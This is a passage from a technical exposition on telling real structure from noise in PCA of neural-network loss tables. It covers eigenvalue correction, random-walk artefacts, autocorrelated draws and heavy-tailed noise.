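The last column, 1 + (ℓ − 1)c², is the variance the researcher would get by taking the leading eigenvector found from 250 draws and computing the same weighted sum of losses over many new draws. For the group of 31, this variance would be about 1.7, though the original eigenvalue was 9.33. Most of the original value came from PCA fitting its weights to chance fluctuations in the 250 draws.

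A sample eigenvector with a squared cosine of only 0.24 can still be useful for interpretation, because most of the examples with the largest weights can be members. In the true eigenvector, each of the 31 members has a weight of 0.18. In the sample eigenvector, the members' weights average about 0.09, and every example's weight, member or not, has a random error of about 0.03. If the researcher sorts the examples by weight, about 24 of the top 31 will be members.

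The list is less reliable when the pattern is spread over more examples. A group of 100 with ρ = 0.03 has almost the same spike, and therefore almost the same squared cosine, but its members' weights average only about 0.05. The top 20 would still include about 17 members, but the top 100 would include only about 55. Reading a few of the top examples may therefore be enough to guess what the group has in common, but a cutoff would identify its members poorly.

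### Correcting the eigenvalues

An outlier always overstates its spike, and the excess is γℓ/(ℓ − 1), which stays above γ however strong the pattern is. Since the relation between ℓ and λ is known, the researcher can invert it:

ℓ = ½[λ + 1 − γ + √((λ + 1 − γ)² − 4λ)].

The formula also works for other noise levels if λ is first divided by σ² and the result is multiplied by σ². An eigenvalue of 9.33 gives back a spike of 4. The correction works on average but magnifies random errors near the threshold. At this eigenvalue, a standard deviation of 0.27 becomes an uncertainty of about 0.5 in the spike. The formula never returns a value between 1 and 3, so if noise produces an eigenvalue slightly above 9, the corrected value will be slightly above 3, which looks like a substantial pattern.

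Inverting the formula is right for estimating how strong a pattern is. But it's often better to shrink the eigenvalue further when estimating the whole covariance matrix. That estimate pairs the eigenvalue with a sample eigenvector that points partly in the wrong direction, and a large eigenvalue along a wrong direction adds error.

Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, calculated the best replacement for an observed eigenvalue under 26 measures of error, assuming γ is at most 1. With 1,000 draws instead of 250, γ is 1, and a spike of 4 appears at 5.33 with a squared cosine of 2/3. The best replacement is 4 for the error in the worst direction (the operator norm), the same as inverting the formula. It is 3 for the sum of squared errors over all entries (the Frobenius norm). It is 2 for both the nuclear norm, which sums the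 absolute eigenvalues of the error matrix, and Stein's loss, which comes from the Gaussian likelihood.

The Frobenius value is the true variance along the sample eigenvector, as in the last column of the table. Donoho and colleagues proved that, for Frobenius and Stein losses, their formulas do as well in large data tables as an "oracle" that knows the true covariance matrix but must use the sample eigenvectors. They also showed that estimating σ² does not increase the loss in the limit, provided the estimate converges to the true value.

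Matan Gavish and David Donoho, in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, consider methods that either keep a component at its observed size or drop it. For a square table, the cutoff in the title corresponds to an eigenvalue of 16/3, or about 5.33, compared with an edge of 4. A component between 4 and 5.33 can be real, but keeping it adds more error than dropping it, because its observed size is inflated and its direction is wrong.

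These formulas assume a few spikes on a flat background. Olivier Ledoit and Sandrine Péché developed a method for general spectra that estimates the true variance along every sample eigenvector. Researchers in finance use such estimators to clean covariance matrices before choosing a portfolio, and judge the estimators by the risk of the resulting portfolio.

A good estimate of the covariance matrix can still give a bad estimate of a pattern's share of the variance. *Error Propagation in Spectral Functionals of Shrinkage Covariance Estimators* (2026) shows that, in the spiked model, raw sample eigenvalues overstate this share and the Ledoit–Péché values understate it. In the running example, a spike of 4 accounts for 0.40 percent of the total variance, but the raw eigenvalue gives 0.93 percent and the Ledoit–Péché value gives 0.17 percent. Only inverting the formula for each outlier gives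 the right share in the limit.

None of these corrections changes the eigenvectors, so a list of examples sorted by weight stays in the same order. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* notes that the direction can be corrected with prior information about the eigenvectors.

### Effective rank and participation ratio

Sampling also biases summaries of the whole spectrum. Besides the effective rank, researchers often use the participation ratio,

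PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

Like the effective rank, the participation ratio equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For the 1,000 unrelated losses, both measures should be 1,000. But the sample eigenvalues from 250 draws add up to about 1,000 and their squares to about 5,000, so the participation ratio is only about 200. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives an effective rank of about 221.

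Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate formula for the bias. They treat the table as a random sample of rows and columns from a much larger one, whose participation ratio is D. If all rows have similar lengths and all columns do too, and p, n and D are large, then

1/PR ≈ 1/p + 1/n + 1/D on average.

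For unrelated losses, D is infinite because each new example adds a dimension, and the formula again gives 200. Small samples also make differences in D look smaller. With p = 1,000 and n = 250, the formula gives a measured participation ratio of about 67 for D = 100 and about 167 for D = 1,000, so a tenfold difference in D would look like a factor of 2.5.

To correct the bias, Chun and colleagues write the numerator and denominator as averages of products of four table entries. The usual estimate includes products that use the same row or column twice where the definition calls for two independent ones. These products are too large on average, so the corrected estimate leaves them out. Taking a ratio still introduces a small bias. The corrected estimate recovered the known dimension in synthetic data, and barely changed with sample size on brain recordings and the activations of a large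 language model.

The corrected estimate can be very unstable when D is much larger than the sample size, because its denominator is then close to zero. The correction also applies to the participation ratio, not to the entropy-based effective rank in *Spectral Lens* and *Fisher Rank Inflation*. Researchers can still compare that effective rank with its value in a noise table of the same shape.

Measurement noise can bias the participation ratio upwards instead. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each row of the table is a token's internal representation in a transformer, averaged over many contexts. The error in these averages adds roughly equal variance in every direction, which makes the representation look higher-dimensional than it is, while the spread of sample eigenvalues makes it look lower-dimensional. The variance from averaging error differed by a factor of 700 between training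 runs with different random seeds, so even a comparison between two models could be misleading.

*Through the Looking Glass* corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing covariances between one half's averages and the other's. Errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they don't contribute to the covariances. Chun and colleagues handle measurement noise in a similar way when they have two recordings of the same inputs and neurons.

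### Patterns below the threshold

A spike below the threshold leaves the largest eigenvalue where it was, but slightly changes the joint distribution of all the eigenvalues. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2012), in *Signal Detection in High Dimension*, studied how much a test can gain from this. Their likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed eigenvalues are with and without spikes. For one spike of known size in Gaussian noise of known variance, the highest achievable probability of detection in large tables is

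1 − Φ(z − √W), with W = −½ ln(1 − (ℓ − 1)²/γ).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate. For a spike of 2.5 and γ = 4, the probability is only 16 percent if the noise variance is known and about 10 percent if it is unknown. For a spike of 2.9, just below the threshold, it is 29 percent with known variance. The limit applies to every test that treats all directions in the space of variables alike, so no other use of the eigenvalues would exceed it.

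Johnstone and Onatski (2015), in *Testing in high-dimensional spiked models*, proved a corresponding result for six classical types of statistical problem, including PCA. Below the threshold, the distributions of the eigenvalues with and without the spike are mutually contiguous, meaning that if an event's probability goes to zero under one, it also goes to zero under the other. A larger table with the same γ therefore cannot make an eigenvalue-based test certain, but reducing γ does help, because it lowers the threshold.

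Several weak patterns are much easier to detect together. With more than one spike, W becomes a sum over all pairs, with (ℓᵢ − 1)(ℓⱼ − 1) in place of (ℓ − 1)². Three spikes of 2.5 give a detection probability of 61 percent and five give 94 percent, though none of them produces an outlier. *Detection of weak signals in high-dimensional complex-valued data* (2012) also finds that the probability can be close to one even when every signal is well below the threshold. Onatski and colleagues found that several existing tests had much less power than the theoretical maximum, while the likelihood-ratio test came close to it in their calculations for two spikes.

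These tests are hard to use on training data. A positive result indicates the eigenvalues don't fit the null, but it doesn't identify the examples responsible, because the leading sample eigenvectors are nearly unrelated to the true ones. Unequal noise variances also change the eigenvalues, so they would probably trigger a test sensitive enough to detect five invisible patterns.

### What prior knowledge can add

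A researcher who can name a group in advance can test the variance of its equally weighted sum directly, even with many candidate groups. Suppose the researcher lists 1,000 groups, perhaps by topic or part of speech, and corrects for testing them all. With 250 draws, a variance above about 1.4 would be significant at the 5 percent level. The group of 100 with a spike of 2.5 would easily exceed that threshold if it were on the list.

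Sometimes the researcher knows only that the group is small. Suppose ten of the 1,000 examples have a pairwise correlation of 0.2. Their spike is 2.8, which is too small to produce an outlier. An exhaustive search would compute the sample variance for every possible group of ten. The largest value produced by noise would rarely exceed 2.25, while the real group would have a variance of 2.8, give or take 0.25. The search would almost always find the real group, but it would have to check about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

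Sparse PCA looks for such patterns without checking every group. Johnstone and Lu's version keeps the variables with the largest sample variances and runs ordinary PCA only on those, which reduces p and therefore the threshold. Paul and Johnstone (2012), in *Augmented Sparse Principal Component Analysis for High Dimensional Data*, combine PCA with a more elaborate way of choosing variables. They prove that, for sufficiently sparse patterns, the error of their method shrinks as fast as any method's can. In other settings, they find that ordinary PCA already achieves the best possible rate.

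Choosing variables by variance would not help with the ten examples, because every loss in the table has variance 1. The same problem arises whenever the researcher standardises the losses first. Searching through the largest pairwise correlations would be more likely to work, since a correlation of 0.2 is about three times the chance error of 0.06.

For larger groups with weaker correlations, the pairwise evidence is too weak to reveal the group. The number of measurements needed grows roughly as the square of the group's size for the known fast sparse PCA methods, but roughly in proportion to the size for exhaustive search. In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet linked this gap to the problem of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network, which no known fast algorithm could solve in the hardest cases.

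Other kinds of prior knowledge have different effects. *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* finds no such gap for patterns that a known generative neural network could have produced. But knowing a pattern's general form may not lower the threshold at all. Amelia Perry and co-authors showed in 2018 that, for Gaussian data and several natural assumptions about the weights in a pattern, no test can reliably detect a spike below the PCA threshold.

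## When successive measurements are correlated

All the thresholds so far assume independent measurements. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because training reaches each one by small steps from the one before. The random draws behind a loss kernel also resemble their predecessors if they come from one sampling chain, which moves through parameter space in small random steps. In either case, 250 columns of the table hold less information than 250 independent ones, and noise can produce eigenvalues far above the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

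The extreme case is a random walk, in which each measurement is the previous one plus fresh noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the PCA of such a walk. They wanted to understand the common plots that project a network's parameters over training onto the first two principal components, which tend to hold most of the variance. The calculation builds on work by James Moore and Hasan Ahmed on the evolution of influenza viruses.

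### PCA of a random walk

A random walk of n steps in p dimensions follows xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ, where the steps ξₜ are independent with mean zero and average squared length 1. If p is much larger than n and the noise is spread over many directions, the steps are almost at right angles to each other and have nearly the same length. Their Gram matrix is therefore close to the identity, which removes almost all the randomness from the problem.

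Let D be the n × n matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −1s just below it. It turns positions into steps by subtracting from each position the one before, so its inverse turns steps back into positions. The Gram matrix of the positions is therefore close to (DᵀD)⁻¹. Apart from one corner, DᵀD has 2s on the diagonal and −1s on either side. Its eigenvectors are approximately waves and its eigenvalues approximately 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). After centring, the Gram matrix of the positions has eigenvalues

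λₖ ≈ 1/[2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The eigenvalues add up to about n²/6, so component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance: 61 percent for the first component, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third. The first twelve together account for about 95 percent. The participation ratio is 2.5 and the effective rank about 5, however many parameters the network has. Every step of the walk goes in a new direction, but someone who didn't know that a random walk produces these figures might conclude from them that training takes place in a handful of dimensions.

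Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The formula matched the simulation very closely, except that it slightly underestimated the smallest components. It also held when the variance of the steps differed by direction.

A random walk's variance can concentrate in a few principal components even when the walk has fewer dimensions than steps. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, simulated 100 independent random walks at 500 time points, and the first two components accounted for 61.0 and 15.4 percent of the variance. This problem particularly interests economists because many economic series behave like random walks. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, proved that a few components account for nearly all the variation in such data even when the series share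 no common factor. The standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also indicate common factors in these data when none exist.

A longer series does not solve this problem. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 100 unrelated series, half of them random walks and half uncorrelated noise. The first three components accounted for 38 percent of the variance with 100 time points and 37 percent with 1,000.

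### Lissajous curves

Along component k, the walk's position at time t is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k. Over the whole walk, the position moves from one end of the first component to the other, and along the second component it moves from one end to the other and back. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that oscillates at different frequencies in two directions. For the first two components the curve is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

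A pure random walk produces this parabola with its turn at the halfway point, whatever the individual steps were. On a plot of training, the turn looks like the network changing direction halfway through the run. Researchers studying a network trained on modular addition plotted a sampling chain this way and saw similar curves. A random walk would have looked much the same, and their other measurements suggested that the chain was behaving well, but they concluded that it must be drifting in some hidden direction.

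Losses can produce the same pattern. If 1,000 losses followed independent random walks over 250 checkpoints, the leading eigenvector would have large weights of one sign for losses that happened to rise and of the opposite sign for losses that happened to fall. A reader would see two opposed groups of examples and a smooth curve over time connecting them.

Neuroscientists have found these waves in recordings of brain activity, and geneticists have found similar ones in maps of genetic variation. M. Shinn called the waves in brain recordings "phantom oscillations". In a comment on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) write that PCA optimises a particular statistical feature of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

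### Momentum, valleys and real networks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed two of the ways in which training differs from a plain random walk. One is momentum, which many training methods use to carry part of each update into the next. Momentum doesn't change each principal component's share of the variance in a long walk, but it shifts variance towards the leading components in a shorter one.

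The loss also pulls the parameters towards a minimum. The simplest model is a walk in a quadratic valley, xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ, where α is the strength of the pull. A walk that starts at the minimum initially behaves like an ordinary random walk. After roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the noise, and the walk wanders at a nearly fixed distance from the minimum. The leading PCA eigenvalues become more equal over time. If the valley is steep in some directions and shallow in others, the shallow directions eventually dominate PCA, because the walk is still spreading out along them.

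They compared these predictions with two models. One was a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The other was ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the parameters at every step for long stretches at the start, middle and end of training. To make PCA feasible for ResNet-50, they projected its parameters onto 30,000 random dimensions.

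Their abstract describes the resulting spectra as resembling those of a random walk with drift, a constant push in one direction. That fits ResNet-50 well, because drift enlarges the first component without changing the others, and ResNet-50's spectrum matched a random walk's except for an oversized first component. The linear model was closer to a walk in a valley. Its path was more directed than a random walk at the start, and by the middle of training its spectrum had flattened except for the first component.

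ResNet-50 reached 71 percent accuracy on validation images, so it had learned a great deal even though most of its spectrum looked like that of a random walk. In a small experiment, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear regression on synthetic data with a fixed correct answer, measured how quickly its steps shrank, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The regression's curves looked very similar to the random walk's, although only the regression was learning.

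### When a turning point may be real

A Lissajous curve is therefore weak evidence of learning, but it isn't evidence of noise, because learning in stages can also produce one. If a network develops in stages, the first principal component tends to track how far that development has progressed. The second component then reverses direction near the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in training steps. Researchers have seen this in several systems, but the general claim is a conjecture that has been only partly proved.

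Deciding between the two explanations takes evidence from outside the PCA plot. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* gives a good example, in which transformers learned to solve regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. They could either memorise the tasks or learn ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, the path in the PCA plot first bent towards the general method and then turned towards memorisation.

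The paper warns that Lissajous curves have such turns anyway, and treats this one as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum at about the time of the turn. The minimum came after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 steps with 128. A random walk would not explain why the loss on new tasks turns at the same moment, or why that moment depends on the number of tasks. However, using only evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different curves.

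### Correlation that fades with time

A sampling chain that has settled around a trained model stays near it, unlike a random walk. Each draw is correlated with those just before and after it but nearly uncorrelated with much earlier or later ones. The simplest description is a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise, so values k steps apart have correlation φᵏ. The walk in a quadratic valley described earlier is the same process, with φ = 1 − α.

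*A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series* (Yao, 2011) and *Eigenvalue distribution of large sample covariance matrices of linear processes* (Pfaffel and Schlemm, 2012) derive the bulk for unrelated variables that all have the same correlation in time. This bulk depends only on γ and the spectral density, which describes how the variance is divided between slow and fast fluctuations. Pfaffel and Schlemm add that subtracting the mean doesn't change the limit. *On the Marčenko-Pastur law for linear time series* (2013) extends the theory to data correlated across variables as well as in time.

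For an autoregressive process with variance 1 and φ of at least 0, the edge is the smallest value of

γ/u + (1 − φ²)/√[(1 + φ² − (1 − φ²)u)² − 4φ²]

for u between 0 and (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With φ = 0 this gives the usual (1 + √γ)². In the running example, γ is 4. If φ = 0.9, the minimum is at u = 0.051, where the two terms are 78.6 and 5.5, so the edge is 84.1 instead of 9.

The detection threshold rises as well. The table assumes that a shared pattern has the same correlation in time as the noise.

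| φ | Bulk edge | Detection threshold for a true eigenvalue | Smallest detectable group with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 5.2 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 84.1 | 15.4 | 145 |

An eigenvalue of 50 from a chain with φ = 0.9 would therefore be unremarkable, even though it is more than five times the edge for independent draws. The correlation may be hard to detect from the histogram, because the curves Yao plots have much the same shape as the Marchenko–Pastur law but extend further.

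These limits apply when the chain is much longer than its correlation time. For shorter chains, Gonzalo and Pitarakis give an approximate formula for the variance shares in terms of c = n(1 − φ), which is roughly the number of correlation times the chain covers. In the running example with φ = 0.9, c is 25 and the formula gives the first component 8.2 percent of the variance. This corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 82, close to the edge calculated above.

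When c is small, the spectrum looks much more like a random walk's. In a simulation of 500 unrelated variables at 100 time points with φ = 0.95, c was 5 and the first two components took 30 and 19 percent of the variance. The second component takes only 15 percent in a pure random walk, so weaker correlation can make a second pattern look more convincing.

### The effective number of measurements

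The effective number of measurements is the number of independent measurements that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. It depends on what the researcher wants to estimate, so substituting it for n in the Marchenko–Pastur formula is problematic. For the mean of one variable, n correlated measurements are equivalent to about n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. For the covariance between two unrelated variables, they are equivalent to n(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²).

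With 250 draws and φ = 0.9, the mean version gives an effective sample size of 13 and puts the edge at 94, while the covariance version gives 26 and puts it at 51. The true edge is 84. With φ = 0.5, they put the edge at 19.9 and 12.8, and the true value is 16.7. The covariance version becomes accurate when γ is small. The mean version becomes accurate when γ is very large, because the largest eigenvalue then depends mainly on the slowest fluctuations.

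Using the covariance version to set a threshold in the running example would therefore misclassify all noise eigenvalues between 51 and 84 as structure. The covariance version does give the right participation ratio for pure noise, about 26 instead of the 200 for independent draws. But no single number can reproduce the whole spectrum, because a table of 26 independent draws has at most 26 nonzero eigenvalues, while the chain's table can have 250.

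### Removing the correlation

The simplest remedy is differencing, which means analysing the change from each measurement to the next. For independent random walks, these changes are independent and the usual theory applies. Gonzalo and Pitarakis found that differencing cut the first component's share of the variance from about 61 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. Differencing also works well when the correlation is strong but fades as measurements get further apart. With φ = 0.9 and γ = 4, the edge falls from 84.1 to 9.2 times the noise variance, and a shared pattern with the same correlation in time keeps its size relative to the noise.

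Differencing independent measurements introduces correlation, because neighbouring differences share a measurement. This raises the edge from 9 to 13.1 times the noise variance. Differencing can also hide a slow pattern under fast noise. If a group's losses fall gradually over 50 checkpoints, the change between neighbouring checkpoints is small, but differencing doubles the variance of any independent measurement error. Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always compare analyses of the original values and the differences. Spectra of parameter updates, such as those from Xu's rolling windows, are already spectra of differences.

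Hamilton and colleagues propose a more flexible version, which predicts each variable from its own past and applies PCA to the forecast errors. This removes the persistence of a random walk but leaves independent noise mostly unchanged. In their mixture of random walks and noise with 100 time points, the first component's share fell from 22.6 to 4.1 percent, close to the 4 percent edge for independent noise in a table of that shape. Forecasting further ahead worked less well, because errors from overlapping forecasts are correlated. With forecasts 24 steps ahead, the standard criterion found at least one nonexistent factor in 99 percent of samples.

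Thinning a sampling chain by keeping only every tenth draw reduces the correlation but discards data. In the example with φ = 0.9, it leaves 25 draws and raises the edge from 84 to 92. Thinning helps when recording the losses takes much more compute than running the chain. A researcher who has enough compute for 250 recordings could run the chain for 5,000 steps and record every twentieth, which would lower the edge to 9.5.

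Using separate chains removes the correlation completely if each contributes one draw and has run long enough that its starting point no longer affects the result. Separate training runs take far more compute, but even a few provide a useful check. In a random walk, the waves over time recur in every run, while the weights on the examples change at random. A researcher should therefore check whether the same examples group together in each run. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this kind when they saw tokens improve at similar times across random seeds.

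### Simulating a correlated null

Another approach is to keep the data unchanged and change the null model. The researcher estimates each variable's autocorrelation, simulates many tables of unrelated variables with the same autocorrelations, and records the largest eigenvalue of each table. The 95th percentile of these values is the threshold. The simulations also capture the finite-sample fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue, which theorems about the bulk leave out.

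Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, describe an early use of the idea. Harald Uhlig was discussing a study that had extracted common factors from 245 quarterly economic series. Uhlig simulated unrelated series with similar persistence, and their components explained almost the same share of the variance as those of the real data. The match was so close that Uhlig first suspected a coding error. The real series may well have had common causes, but the share of variance explained was not evidence of them.

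The simulation should give each variable its own autocorrelation. Onatski and Wang proved that the leading components of strongly persistent variables still converge to waves when the variables differ in persistence, and that the waves' shapes depend on an average of the variables' covariances over time. Estimates of φ from short series tend to be too low, which makes the threshold too lenient. If the true value in the running example were 0.9 and the estimate 0.885, the simulated edge would be about 73 instead of 84, and pure noise would usually exceed it. Shuffling each variable's measurements avoids estimating φ, but it destroys the correlation in time, so it gives the null for independent measurements.

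## When a few extreme values dominate

Correlated draws raise the edge for the whole table. But even when every draw is independent, a single large enough number in the table can produce an outlier. Such numbers are common in data with heavy tails, where extreme values occur often enough that high moments, such as the average fourth power, are very large or infinite. Losses may well have heavy tails, because a small change in a model's parameters can occasionally turn a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one.

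The usual model is a power law, in which the probability that an entry exceeds s in absolute value falls as s^(−μ), where μ is the tail exponent. Moments of order μ and above are infinite. Student's t distribution with μ degrees of freedom has such a tail.

### One large entry

Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, calculated what happens when one entry of an otherwise ordinary noise table is S standard deviations from zero. It produces an outlier only if S > (np)^(1/4), and the outlier is then at

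λ = (γ + S²/n)(1 + n/S²).

This is the formula for a real spike, with ℓ − 1 replaced by S²/n, the variance that the entry alone adds to its row. The threshold is also the same, because S > (np)^(1/4) is equivalent to S²/n > √γ. With 1,000 examples and 250 draws, the threshold is 22.4 standard deviations. An entry of 27.4 standard deviations gives an eigenvalue of 9.33, the same as the outlier from the group of 31 examples with ρ = 0.1.

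The fourth moment matters because of this threshold. The largest of np entries is typically of order (np)^(1/μ). If μ is above 4, this grows more slowly than (np)^(1/4), so large tables rarely contain an entry big enough to matter, and the Tracy–Widom law holds in the limit. If μ is below 4, such entries become more numerous as the table grows. Ding and Yang's condition makes this rule precise.

For exponents below 4, a different law replaces Tracy–Widom. Soshnikov had found it for symmetric matrices with exponents below 2, in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices*. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, extended the result to exponents up to 4 and to sample covariance matrices. If b is the size that one entry in the table exceeds on average, then

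P(nλ₁/b² ≤ x) → exp(−x^(−μ/2)),

which is a Fréchet distribution. The top eigenvalues are essentially the squares of the largest entries, divided by n. For Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom, b is about 47 in the running example, and the limit puts the median of λ₁ near 11. The formula for a single entry, which also counts the surrounding noise, puts it near 16.

### How often Student-t noise crosses the threshold

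The table below uses the rule for a single entry to estimate how badly the Gaussian test fails when the noise is independent Student-t with variance 1. The critical value is 9.08, the 5 percent value from the running example.

| Degrees of freedom | Fourth moment | Average number of entries above 22.4 | Tables in which one entry alone pushes λ₁ above 9.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | infinite | 9.5 | about 99% |
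| 4 | infinite | 1.5 | about 60% |
| 5 | finite | 0.24 | about 13% |
| 6 | finite | 0.04 | about 2% |

The full false-positive rates are higher because ordinary noise adds its usual 5 percent and many moderately large entries together raise the edge slightly. With five degrees of freedom, the edge rises by about 0.1, roughly one standard deviation of λ₁, so the total rate is probably closer to 30 percent than to 13.

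Five degrees of freedom satisfy the condition for the Tracy–Widom law, but convergence to it is slow. The expected number of entries large enough to produce an outlier falls only as (np)^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many examples and 100 times as many draws. In a simulation by Biroli and colleagues with μ = 5, a symmetric matrix with 1,000 rows had a 75 percent chance of containing such an entry. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) concludes that at any finite size the power-law tail of λ₁ can completely mask the Tracy–Widom distribution.

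### When a whole draw is scaled up

Extreme values can also occur together. Some random perturbations may move the parameters further from their trained values than others do, so that all 1,000 losses deviate more than usual, some upwards and some downwards.

A table is far more sensitive to a draw whose losses all deviate more than those in other draws than it is to a single large entry. If every loss in one draw deviates by 22 percent more than in the others, the draw reaches the threshold for an outlier. If every loss deviates three times as much, the outlier is near 37. These figures come from applying the spike formula to the Gram matrix, treating the unusual draw as a variable with a larger variance.

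When many draws differ in scale, the bulk itself widens. Suppose 25 of the 250 draws have variance 5.5 and the rest have variance 0.5, so the average variance is still 1. Lee and Schnelli's edge formula, applied to the Gram matrix, puts the edge near 30 instead of the usual 9. Someone using the usual edge would mistake about 25 noise eigenvalues for structure.

All stocks tend to move more on turbulent days, so *The Student ensemble of correlation matrices* (Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, 2007) models each entry as σₜηᵢₜ, where σₜ is a random scale shared by all variables at time t. If σₜ has a power-law tail with exponent μ, the bulk has no upper edge, and its density falls off as λ^(−1−μ/2). By contrast, independent heavy-tailed entries with μ between 2 and 4 leave the Marchenko–Pastur bulk intact but add outliers. A histogram of one loss can't distinguish the two cases, because that loss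 may follow the same Student-t distribution in both.

The distribution of the largest eigenvalue also depends on how the scales behave. *Extreme eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices under generalized elliptical models with applications* (2023) shows that unbounded scales lead to a Gumbel or Fréchet distribution. Bounded scales can lead to a Tracy–Widom, Weibull, Gaussian or mixed distribution. No single critical value therefore works for all tables like these, but the paper proposes a procedure for detecting spikes in them.

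### Looking at both sets of weights

A single extreme entry can produce the same eigenvalue as a real pattern, but its eigenvector looks different. Each outlier eigenvalue has two sets of weights, one over the examples and one over the draws (the corresponding eigenvector of the Gram matrix). Checking whether each set is concentrated on a few items helps to identify the cause of the outlier.

| Likely cause | Weights over examples | Weights over draws |
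|---|---|---|
| One extreme entry | concentrated | concentrated |
| One draw with a larger scale | spread out | concentrated |
| One very volatile example, or a very small group | concentrated | spread out |
| A broad shared pattern | spread out | spread out |

The number 1/Σvᵢ⁴ measures the spread of an eigenvector whose squared weights sum to 1. It is about 333 for a random direction among 1,000 examples and about 213 for the sample eigenvector of the group of 31. It is about 17 for the eigenvector for the single entry of 27.4, because one example has a weight of 0.49, compared with a typical weight of 0.03.

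The check alone can't show whether a concentrated eigenvector matters. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) applies similar measures to weight matrices and treats concentration as a sign that an eigenvector is more structured. In a loss table, a concentrated eigenvector could reflect a rare event in which the model really failed on one input. A researcher can run new draws to see whether that event recurs, and should do the same for a broad pattern over the examples that appears in only one draw.

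### Standardising, clipping and ranking

The easiest protection against single extreme entries is to analyse correlations. Dividing a loss by its standard deviation over 250 draws ensures that none of its values can exceed √250, or 15.8, which is below the threshold of 22.4. This works whenever there are more variables than measurements, though several extreme values in the same draw can still combine. However, if one value of a loss is 30 times its usual deviation, standardising shrinks the loss's other values by about half, and with them its correlations with the rest of its group.

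Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. If the limit is 5 standard deviations, a lone clipped entry adds only 0.1 to its row's variance, far below the 2 needed for an outlier eigenvalue. But clipping also removes real patterns that consist of rare, large changes. If ten losses jump by 30 standard deviations in the same draw, they add 36 to the variance of their shared pattern. Clipping reduces this to 1, so the outlier disappears. The result also depends on the limit, so the researcher should choose it before looking at the eigenvalues.

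Another option is to replace each loss by its rank among the 250 draws. If the losses are independent of one another and across draws, the ranks in each row are a random permutation whatever the original distribution (apart from ties), so simulating random permutations gives an exact null. For Gaussian data, ranking weakens the signal only slightly. A correlation of 0.1 becomes about 0.095, and the spike from the group of 31 falls from 4 to about 3.9. But ranks discard the size of a change, so a group that shares only occasional large jumps is much harder to find.

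None of these methods fully removes a shared scale. If every loss takes an extreme value in one draw, that draw's ranks will all be near the top or bottom and will still produce an eigenvalue of about 13.5. The researcher can instead divide each draw by its root-mean-square deviation over the 1,000 losses. Biroli and colleagues tried a similar correction on daily stock returns, and the spectrum moved closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law but remained distinctly different. They suggest that the scale may change separately for different groups of stocks, or that real patterns may remain inside the bulk.

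A more careful version, known to statisticians as Tyler's estimator, takes the correlations into account when judging how extreme a draw is. If xₜ is the list of centred losses at draw t, the estimator is the matrix E that satisfies

E = (1/n) Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ/(xₜᵀE⁻¹xₜ/p),

up to an overall scale. Computing it means starting with a guess for E and updating it repeatedly. The scale σₜ cancels from every term, and Biroli and colleagues found that the eigenvalues return to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Their simulations, with 2.5 measurements per variable, matched it closely. But E must be invertible, which requires at least as many measurements as variables. It cannot be computed for 1,000 losses and 250 draws unless the researcher modifies the equation, for example by pulling E towards the identity matrix.

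### Power-law spectra without extreme entries

Eigenvalues can follow a power law even when the entries do not. Suppose a table contains 1,000 independent Gaussian patterns whose variances follow a power law, and each pattern is spread evenly over all 1,000 losses. Every loss is then Gaussian with the same variance, so none has a heavy tail, but the true eigenvalues follow a power law.

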